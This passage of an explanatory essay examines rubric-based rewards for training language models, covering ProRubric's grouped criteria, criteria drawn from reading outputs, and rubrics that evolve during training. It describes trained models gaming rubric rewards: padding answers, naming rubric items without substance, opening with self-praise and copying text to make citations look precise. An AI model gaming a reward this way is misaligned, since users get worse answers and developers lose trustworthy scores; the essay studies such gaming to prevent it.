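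The scoring model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (macro-F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), though it did worse on complex responses. How far the score fell depends heavily on the judge. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, it fell only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. Both judges, and a third from another family, scored the trained model below the untrained one.

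### What the reward favored before training

The researchers also looked for the incentive directly, without training a model. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to mimic what trained models do, and scored them again. On a scale of 0 to 100, naming a specific item from the rubric without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test didn't lower it at all. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1, so the 0.9-point drop was no bigger than the noise.

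An answer could therefore lose its most important sentence, gain an irrelevant term and score about 6 points higher. Correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward even more than empty additions did, by 22.7 points, perhaps because it happened to satisfy several criteria at once. The weighted sum favored longer answers whether or not the additions had substance.

### Criteria that must hold together

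The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. In medicine, these follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the response complies with every criterion in it. If q is 1 when the response complies with a criterion (by having a virtue or avoiding a fault) and 0 when it doesn't, then

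group verdict = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = sum of (group weight × group verdict) / sum of group weights

A group's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights. If any criterion in the group scores zero, the whole product is zero. Sadler objected that splitting quality into criteria loses the relations between the parts. A group restores one such relation, because each criterion counts only when none of the others scores zero.

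In the ibuprofen rubric, the bleeding warning (5 points), the advice to ask a pharmacist (3) and the absence of a recommended dose (4) could form a group that earns its 12 points only if all three criteria are met. The alternative painkiller (2) would stay separate. The score of the answer that omits only the warning would then fall from 9/14 to 2/14.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving. If the criteria hold independently of one another, raising p on one criterion increases the expected reward at the rate

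(group weight / total weight) × product of p for the other criteria in the group

Suppose the policy gives the bleeding warning 10 percent of the time, and mentions a pharmacist and avoids recommending a dose 90 percent of the time each. The table shows how much it gains by raising the probability of one criterion by 0.1:

| Criterion improved | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding warning | 0.036 | 0.069 |
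| Pharmacist or doctor | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Alternative painkiller | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Grouping nearly doubles the gain from learning to include the missing warning, because responses usually contain the other two parts already. It reduces the gain from mentioning a pharmacist more often than the model already does, because that mention is rarely worth anything without the warning.

Grouping can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, so the answer with the false twenty-minute claim still gets 14/14. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group however good the rest is. Adding more material can outweigh a points deduction, but it can't outweigh a failure clause, at least within the same group. A person or model still has to think of the condition.

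When the researchers repeated the editing test, grouping the original criteria removed the reward for naming an item (−0.3), and under ProRubric the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the ProRubric score by only 2.2 points. Perhaps many of the untrained model's answers were already failing the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't lower their score on it any further.

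### An improvement that stops short of the untrained model

Training with ProRubric gave an appropriateness score of 36.8 and coverage of 35.0, both better than with the weighted sum. The answer about the baby's fever shrank to 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But the appropriateness score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose the ProRubric model over the untrained one, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one about 80 percent of the time, excluding ties.

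One reason the researchers give for the shortfall is a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers are appropriate but leave out most of what the rubrics require. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also trained a model to imitate high-scoring example responses, with no reward, and it scored 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. That model did worse than the untrained one on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science, but it shows that good coverage doesn't require inappropriate answers.

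Their other reason is more convincing. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so the policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and its answers still grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. One of the paper's own examples shows how much compensation remains. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups:

- recognizing the emergency (59 points)
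- possible causes (118)
- tests to expect (36)
- clear communication (20)

An answer that fails to recognize the emergency can still earn 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent.

### Missing criteria or the weighted sum

Mahmoud and colleagues had already found judges preferring a model's answers from before rubric training, and they blamed rubrics that leave important faults unmentioned. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts most of the blame on the weighted sum. Its best evidence comes from changing one part of the reward at a time:

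| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
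| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Missing criteria can't explain that gain, because the grouped rubric had the same omissions. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since answers that were 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave formatting none, but this didn't help. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates weighting from aggregation, the rule for combining scores, a distinction that fits this result. A critical criterion with triple the weight still adds its points independently, so points from enough minor criteria can still make up for failing it.

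However, two thirds of the loss remained after grouping, so the weighted sum leaves much of it unexplained. The row with one added criterion supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view, because it keeps the weighted sum and fills a gap in the rubric. The new criterion covered whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. It recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as grouping did. The researchers don't count this as part of their remedy, since the criterion measures nearly the same thing as the appropriateness score. That is a fair reason to discount the size of the gain, but the rubrics did lack a criterion for what physicians want.

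Adding the criterion to ProRubric recovered 17.1 points, or about 61 percent of the loss. The paper's conclusion that aggregation largely decides whether training helps is therefore too strong. In this experiment, the weighted sum and the missing criterion seem to have caused similar losses, and fixing both still left the model 11 points short.

The two explanations also overlap, because a rubric writer can put a rule for combining criteria into the wording of the criteria. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied criteria that should count only if another one holds. For example, a response should get credit for using evidence only if its facts are right. With a plain sum, their models averaged 66.5 across three benchmarks. Writing the conditions into the criteria and keeping the sum raised the average to 70.2, and putting the conditions into the formula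 raised it to 73.3. Changing the wording alone therefore produced a little over half of the improvement. They also point out that no formula can recover a criterion the rubric omits.

The remedy doesn't have to be all-or-nothing. In the table, a judge that read the original list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues had similarly found that an overall rating slightly beat their weighted sum. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well as the strict version (36.3). The researchers therefore claim only that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results is harmful here, not that strict grouping is best.

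### Science, dialogue and writing

The same researchers trained separate models on rubrics for science, dialogue and writing. They had two judges, who saw no rubric, compare each model's answers with the untrained model's. They also scored appropriateness on four general criteria, including whether the answer avoids repetition and unhelpful material.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained model | Change in appropriateness |
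|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

The percentages exclude ties and cases where a judge's preference changed when the order of the answers was swapped. In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, and its answers became more appropriate. In dialogue, both judges also preferred it, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. A weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse, and the researchers don't know why writing improved.

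In science the judges almost completely disagreed. The trained model's answers covered more of what the questions called for but were also more repetitive. Of the trained model's answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1 percent passed its own separate check for repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. An overall verdict therefore also lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another, by an amount that nobody has written down and that differs from judge to judge.

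The kind of criteria may explain part of the difference between subjects. Many medical criteria are met if an answer mentions something. A science criterion might require the derivation of a threshold energy, which the policy can't satisfy just by naming an item, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. Grouping the original science criteria helped little, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points. But the science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria against 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of its rubrics' form.

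Users sometimes want breadth. Someone who asks for every known method in a field will find a long list more useful than a selective summary. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers a scholarly question, the weighted sum scored higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

### The cost of all-or-nothing groups

The strictest rule puts every criterion into one group, so a response earns the reward only if it meets them all. *AdvancedIF* used this rule to train a model to follow instructions, and the model met every criterion on 58.1 percent of test prompts, compared with 53.6 percent when the reward was the share of criteria met. The rule suits this task because a user who asks for five hikes in order of length wants both the right number and the right order. The test also counted only perfect responses, which favors training with this rule. But rewarding the share of criteria met worked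 better for instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4 percent).

A strict rule can leave the policy with little to learn from, because GRPO needs responses to the same prompt to earn different rewards. When the ProRubric researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of eight responses had identical rewards. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a more extreme case from document retrieval, where a hit-or-miss reward varied within only 6.5 percent of sets.

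Judging errors also matter more when a response must meet every criterion in a group to get credit. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 92 percent of the time, roughly the agreement Mahmoud and colleagues measured for their stronger judge, and its errors are independent. A response that meets all eight criteria in a group will then get credit only about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). In ProRubric, the judge gives a single verdict on each group, which avoids multiplying separate errors but requires the judge to check many requirements at once.

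Lv and colleagues found that strict conditions between criteria can work worse than none. On 500 HealthBench conversations, their model scored 56.7 with a plain sum and 54.6 when a criterion earned no points unless the criterion it depended on was met. A softer rule raised the score to 62.9. It multiplies the dependent criterion's score by q + (1 − q)·λ, where q is the estimated probability that the other criterion is met and λ is the share of credit that remains if it isn't. Suppose the 2 points for an alternative painkiller depend on the bleeding warning, with λ = 0.2. If the judge estimates a 50 percent chance that the response includes the warning, the alternative earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its points, or 1.2.

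Another compromise is to keep the sum but let a few criteria veto it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the reward for questions about images to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, and used the additional criteria to distinguish among the responses that pass. Their full method beat training on final answers alone, by 78.1 to 76.4 in one comparison, but they did not test the veto separately. *CARE* (2026) reserves the veto for criteria that target known forms of gaming.

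A bad criterion affects the score more when it has a veto or belongs to a strict group. In the car accident example, the emergency group also requires telling the user not to eat or drink, so an answer that sends the user straight to the hospital but omits this detail loses all 59 points. In the sodium bicarbonate example, a response that rightly advised against the drug would lose only the dose criterion's points under a weighted sum, but it would lose all of the group's points if that criterion were in a strict group.

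## Finding criteria by reading the outputs

Experts writing a list of criteria may leave out qualities that they would notice at once in an actual response, and no formula for combining verdicts can make up for a missing criterion. They can instead judge some responses first, explain their judgments, and build the list from those explanations. Researchers developed a way of doing this with writing teachers before language model developers adopted a similar method.

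### A writing program without a rubric

The count of 89 criteria at a single university comes from Broad (2003), in *What We Really Value*. He studied the first-year English program at a large public university in the American Midwest, which he calls City University. In the early 1990s, 50 instructors there used no rubric when they passed or failed students on portfolios of four essays. They met in large groups to vote on sample texts and argue about the votes. Then they split into groups of three to decide whether to pass students whose own teacher had given them a C or lower.

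Broad recorded these meetings and interviewed participants. *Studying Rubric-Free Assessment at City University*, the book's chapter on methods, describes how he analyzed more than 700 pages of notes, transcripts and documents. Using grounded theory, the approach that Glaser and Strauss founded, he coded every passage in which someone gave a reason for passing or failing a text. His first list had 124 factors. He merged those that belonged together, putting "dialogue" under "detail and description", for example, and ended with 89:

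| Kind of criterion | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Textual (the writing itself) | 46 | Significance, liveliness, clichés, taking risks, grammar, endings |
| Contextual (the student and the course) | 22 | Progress over the term, readiness for the next course, plagiarism, lateness |
| Other factors | 21 | Comparison with other texts, disagreement among evaluators |

Among the textual criteria, mechanics such as grammar and spelling took up the most discussion, with 1,571 lines of transcript. Significance, roughly whether the writer had discovered something worth saying, took up 731. Broad cautions that the amount of discussion doesn't measure importance.

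Some instructors treated one contextual criterion, fulfilling the assignment, as a requirement for passing. One said an essay called "Pops" would pass as a response to one assignment and fail as a response to another. A colleague thought how a student treated the topic should hardly matter. The program had never settled the question, so a student's result could depend on who read the portfolio.

Other influences on the verdicts were harder to defend. Instructors made up details about students they had never met and based their judgments partly on those details. They were also harsher in the practice sessions, where failing a text hurt nobody, and one instructor suspected colleagues of trying to outdo each other at spotting errors. A list of what judges respond to can therefore include things they shouldn't reward. A reward model trained on these verdicts would have learned from the same influences,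 but nobody would have seen them written down.

The count of 89 depends on where Broad decided one criterion ended and the next began, and another researcher might have divided them differently. He could count only the reasons people said aloud. And because he became interested in criteria only after he had collected the data, he never asked the instructors what they meant by words like "voice".

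### Dynamic criteria mapping

Few departments can spend months on transcripts, so Broad designed a shorter procedure, which he calls dynamic criteria mapping:

1. A varied group of teachers chooses sample texts with many kinds of strengths and faults, including some that readers will probably disagree about.
2. The teachers vote to pass or fail each text and explain why. Two scribes write down every criterion anyone mentions, and the passage it refers to, without sorting them.
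3. Teachers add criteria that come up while they grade their own students' work.
4. After the term, small groups sort the raw list into clusters, checking each cluster against the recorded comments.
5. The teachers debate which of these criteria they ought to use and how much each should matter.
6. They publish the resulting map with the sample texts, and revise it from time to time.

Broad has repeatedly seen groups spoil the fourth step by sorting the comments too quickly under familiar headings, which Glaser would have called forcing. In the fifth step, a department can decide that imagined details about a student shouldn't count.

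*Instructions for Classroom Dynamic Criteria Mapping* (Broad, 2005) describes a version for a single class, in which students collect their teacher's written comments on their work and infer what the teacher values. According to the book, students do this because they have better evidence than the teacher, who knows only what he or she *thinks* matters. A developer could do the same with an expert's existing comments on a model's responses.

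Broad considers it a serious blunder for one department to adopt another's map of criteria, because the criteria came from particular texts and because teachers learn a lot from making the map themselves. That is sensible advice for a writing program, but if two language model developers each develop their own criteria, they can't compare their scores.

### Criteria drift

Broad assumes that people can't discover their standards just by thinking about them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in people who build applications with language models. Their tool, EvalGen, helps a developer write automatic checks on a model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, as short programs or instructions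 for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

Nine practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The sample task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift".

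Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two of them had a criterion that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat names in hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

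Participants who add a criterion for a newly discovered fault have clearly learned something. It is harder to judge a change from "all" to "most", because the original rule may have been too strict or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. The grades alone can't show which, so a developer has to consider what the list of names is for and whether its users could accept the exceptions.

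Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people working for 40 minutes is too small and short to establish this, and the criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt they would have, because people were changing the criteria to suit the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. But eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the criteria GPT-4 suggested from the prompt alone matched what they wanted. It seems that a list written in advance can get a lot right and still need correcting.

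Later work has found experts revising their criteria in other settings. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who compared a chatbot's outputs with a model judge's scores. Where they disagreed with the judge, they tried to clarify the wording, refine the scales and add guidance. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), researchers looking for a model's coding errors found ambiguities in their own coding rules and had to correct some of the human labels they had used as the right answers.

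*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) agrees that criteria should come from the outputs, but points out that listing criteria isn't enough for scoring. Someone also has to compare outputs that deserve different scores and see which criteria separate them. If good and bad answers about ibuprofen all mention the drug by name, "names the drug" describes them accurately but doesn't help tell them apart.

### Error analysis

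Among developers, the usual name for this kind of reading is error analysis. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on it, borrow open coding from qualitative research. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. The procedure that Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* goes roughly like this:

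1. Collect a varied sample of about 100 outputs.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read them and write a note, in free text, about anything that is wrong.
3. Group similar notes and count the notes in each group.
4. Keep reading until new outputs neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the existing groups.
5. Use the groups to decide what to check for.

The stopping rule in step 4 is called saturation, another term from grounded theory.

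Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 answers that a model gave to questions about painkillers, in batches of 20, and notes every separate fault. The notes fall into five groups:

| Fault | 1–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buries an urgent warning | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Ignores a medicine the user mentioned | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Doesn't ask for a fact it needs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
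| Makes a false statement about a drug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Tells the user to stop a prescribed drug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **New groups** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The last 40 answers added no new group, so the pharmacist stops reading and turns the groups into criteria. "Ignores a medicine the user mentioned" becomes "takes into account every medicine the user mentions", and "buries an urgent warning" becomes "puts any urgent warning in the first two sentences". An answer that falsely claims ibuprofen leaves the body within twenty minutes would now lose points, provided the judge recognizes the claim as false.

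How often a fault appears doesn't determine how much weight it should get. Buried warnings are the most common fault, but the one answer that told someone to stop a prescribed drug may be the most dangerous. If the drug was a blood thinner, following that advice could lead to a stroke.

A list built this way also contains only faults. Broad's scribes also recorded praise, but a developer who reads only for errors may never notice the unusual answer that asks about weak or numb legs. A bias toward faults could still be useful for training, because the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined gave little weight to avoiding faults.

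Criteria also need a judge who can apply them. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) suggest that an expert label 100 to 200 outputs for every kind of failure that needs a model judge, and keep 40 to 45 percent of them for one final test. By these rules of thumb, the pharmacist's five criteria could take several hundred labeled answers, even if some answers serve for more than one criterion.

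### What a sample of 100 can miss

If a failure occurs in a share p of outputs, the probability that a random sample of n outputs doesn't contain it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure that occurs once in 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the pharmacist's sample of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). One that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of not appearing, yet if the model answers a million questions, about a thousand of its answers will contain that failure.

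According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the share of future observations that will be of unseen kinds is about equal to the share of the sample made up of kinds seen exactly once. One of the pharmacist's 43 notes is the only one in its group, so about 2 percent of future faults should be of kinds that aren't on the list. The estimate doesn't cover how much harm those faults will do.

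How soon saturation occurs also depends on the coder. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared human and model coding of 99 interview transcripts. An unmodified model produced no new codes after about 15 participants. The human coders found the common codes within 20 to 30 participants, but had to read all 99 transcripts to find all the more scattered ones. A coder who makes fewer distinctions stops finding new codes sooner, so early saturation can be a sign of shallow reading.

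Developers can look for rare failures by reading user complaints or sampling more outputs on risky topics. They can also read more outputs overall, though this becomes a lot of work. Husain and Shankar would like at least 30 failing examples in the final test of a judge. To find that many examples of a failure that occurs once in 100 answers, developers would need to read about 3,000 answers.

Reading outputs can reveal only failures that have already happened, and only to a reader who recognizes them. For rare and serious failures, experts do better to write criteria in advance. For example, a pharmacist who knows that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease can write a criterion against recommending it to them before a model does so.

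### Letting a model do the coding

Models can read far more outputs than people can. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for records of AI agents at work. One model labels what happens in each record and attaches a quotation as evidence. Another groups the labels into categories, batch by batch. A third compares each batch with the running list, adds, merges, splits or flags categories, and logs every change. The process stops when two batches in a row add fewer new categories than a set threshold.

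Experts had already classified the agents' failures by hand on three benchmarks. The automated categories covered 74 to 91 percent of the experts' failure types and included some the experts had not listed, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

This is impressive, but I have some reservations. GPT-5-mini did the coding and GPT-5 judged whether its categories matched the experts', so both may miss the same things. The match fell to 58 percent on one benchmark when the comparison was with the experts' explanations of individual failures. The stopping rule is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because the third model is told to merge a new category into an old one whenever they are compatible. Lu and colleagues found that different models produced similar categories from the same records, which suggests that the categories don't mainly reflect one model's habits.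 They acknowledge that this can't rule out biases shared by all the models, and they advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

For *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), researchers coded 705 reports of software failures by hand, partly because new kinds of failure are often missing from a model's training data. A model can also omit a category that a person has already noticed. In one lesson of Husain and Shankar's course, ChatGPT grouped a set of notes and left out the failure to use a tool (Bakshi, 2025, *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*).

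Readers may not notice what the model's codes lack, because the codes read well. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025), four experts compared codes for interviews with software engineers without knowing which came from a model. They chose the model's codes over those of experienced researchers 58 times out of 95. The paper suggests that polished wording may be part of the reason. In a separate rating, the model's codes scored lowest on balancing what interviewees said outright with what they implied. A model that codes medical answers might therefore catch a missing dose but overlook a condescending tone.

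Husain and Shankar want a person to read at least the first 30 outputs without suggestions from a model, since these can bias the reader. The model then searches the rest for similar cases, and the person accepts or rejects each one. This protects the reader's judgment, but searching for more cases of known failures is unlikely to find new kinds. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) combined the codes of five models, but this would still leave out any failure that all five missed.

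### Overfitting and comparability

Criteria that people write after reading a model's answers can fit those answers too closely, a concern Szymanski and colleagues raised. The pharmacist might have written "doesn't confuse paracetamol with aspirin" because one answer confused the two, when the real problem was confusing any two drugs. The obvious precaution is to test the criteria on new outputs. To evaluate the tool *Evalet* (2025), researchers generated 100 new outputs per task, picked out examples of common grading problems, and checked whether users' revised criteria corrected them.

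But a fresh sample from the same model doesn't help with comparisons between models. If all the criteria come from one model's mistakes, the rubric will penalize that model's characteristic faults and may omit the other model's. The developer needs to read outputs from both models before finalizing the criteria, preferably without knowing which model produced each output.

Changing the criteria also makes old scores misleading. Suppose a model scores 0.82 on the first version of a rubric. The developer adds a criterion on accuracy, and a new model scores 0.79 on the second version. If the old model's stored answers score only 0.74 on the second version, the new model is better, even though its score looks like a decline. Developers can avoid this confusion by dating each version and regrading old outputs whenever the rubric changes. Regrading costs little with a model judge but may cost too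 much with experts, and developers can't regrade a rival's unpublished outputs. In their reporting checklist, Chehbouni and colleagues ask whether the criteria changed after the developers tuned the judge and what made them stop.

Keeping the rubric fixed doesn't guarantee that human scores are comparable either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between rounds, the experimenters tuned the idea-selection system to match the first ratings. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a 0–10 scale. But each researcher also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, and those ratings rose by 0.44 points on average. The improvement disappeared once the experimenters subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea.

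The rise of 0.44 could have been chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the researchers had become more lenient. But a gain of 0.29 means little when people's ratings of the same idea vary this much. The importance they gave to criteria such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly, so their scores could move without any detectable change in their priorities. This experiment repeated only one idea per person, but a developer could mix several old outputs into every round of grading to detect such shifts.

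None of these precautions keeps the pharmacist's 100 answers up to date if the model is still in training and its answers keep changing.

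## Changing the rubric as the model trains

A rubric written before training goes out of date because its writers can read only the responses that exist at the time. Suppose the pharmacist's 100 answers came from the untrained model, and none contained self-praise. After several hundred training steps, many answers might open with a claim to be accurate and complete, as some did in the experiments on gaming, and no criterion would penalize this.

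A fixed rubric also gives no credit for new strengths. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One response adds a needless remark about acid, another adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, and both get full marks. The paper treats the remark about specificity as a merit that the rubric misses. But the remark is wrong, since sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, and a criterion drawn from a plausible response like this one can easily reward an error.

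Researchers have proposed several remedies since 2025. Some add criteria for qualities the rubric omitted. Others only make the existing criteria harder to exploit, so they don't address errors that no criterion covers, such as the false claim that ibuprofen leaves the body within twenty minutes.

### Turning differences between responses into criteria

The method of Rezaei and colleagues adds criteria at every training step:

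1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight responses to a prompt. The comparison model is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads the responses in pairs, one from each side, along with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
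3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge grades the responses on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The new criteria last for one step. When the same prompt comes up again, the process starts over from the human-written list.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and compared it with versions trained on other rubrics. The table gives win rates in percent:

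| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (initial model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing two responses worked better than reading one at a time. But on AlpacaEval, the last version's gain over the starting model falls from 25 points to 2.2 after correcting for length. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, accuracy rose from 36.2 percent with the human-written rubrics to 38.1 percent, or about four more correct answers on its 198 questions.

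Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria. The error in each training update, meaning its distance from the update that the true reward would produce, is then at most

typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the unlisted criteria

Listing a criterion that matters lowers this limit. The argument doesn't cover new criteria that are irrelevant or wrong, so it depends on o3-mini choosing good ones.

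*DR Tulu* applies a similar idea to research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results on each question and writes criteria that apply throughout training. At each training step, it also reads the current responses and the sources the agent found, then writes more criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant new facts, while negative ones penalize bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look precise.

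The search results give the rubric writer facts it may not have learned in training. When the rubrics were fixed, training with search-based ones raised the policy's average score on four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. In a longer run, letting the rubric evolve raised the score by as much as 2 points, and the advantage grew as training continued.

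To keep the list short, *DR Tulu* discards any added criterion on which all the responses get the same score. It ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps those at the top. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the ibuprofen question, and the judge checks four added criteria:

| Criterion | Answers that meet it | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an alternative painkiller | 8 of 8 | 0 | Discarded |
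| Cites a source for its advice | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Ranked first |
| Asks about weak or numb legs | 1 of 8 | 0.33 | Ranked second |
| Says correctly how long ibuprofen lasts | 0 of 8 | 0 | Discarded |

Discarding a criterion that every answer fails doesn't change the advantages at that step. But a fault that all eight answers share may be the most urgent one to fix. When a correct answer appears later, the criterion that would have rewarded it is gone, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the difference and write the criterion again.

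### Searching for gaps before training begins

Other methods improve the rubric before training and then keep it fixed. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these improvements should focus on the best responses, because ranking errors among them do the most harm.

Their model gives each of the starting model's responses a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly. The proxy reward gives each response a score u, also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it may put the responses in the wrong order. Training multiplies the probability of a response by an amount proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means stronger training. If q(u) is the true quality of responses with score u, then

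win rate against the starting model = ∫ q(u)·e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For β = 0.1, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90 percent. If the reward reverses the order of the worse half of the responses, the win rate drops only to 89.8 percent, because the trained policy almost never produces them. If it reverses the order of the better half, the win rate drops to about 60 percent.

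The model assumes that responses with the same score are equally good. An incomplete rubric violates this assumption because an accurate answer and one with the twenty-minute claim can both score 14/14. The result therefore shows where ranking errors matter most, but not how to find a missing criterion.

To find criteria, Zhang and colleagues collect responses from models stronger than the policy and score them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds or refines criteria to distinguish them, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

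The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the trained base model won 21.7 percent of comparisons. Refining the rubrics with one pair of responses from a weaker model raised the win rate to 22.4 percent, one pair from a stronger model to 26.5 percent, and four pairs from varied strong models to 34.4 percent. The most refined rubrics also delayed the point at which further training made the model worse.

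GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. The experimenters did this to rule out a mismatch between two judges' preferences, but it may make the method look better than it is. On HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, the score rose more modestly, from 0.300 to 0.351. Even the refined rubrics identified the better of two good responses in only 47.9 percent of cases, up from 40.3 percent, with ties counted as errors.

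Answers from strong models are also unlikely to contain the tricks that a policy learns in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those tricks directly. Their system, RubricArmor, uses language models in five steps:

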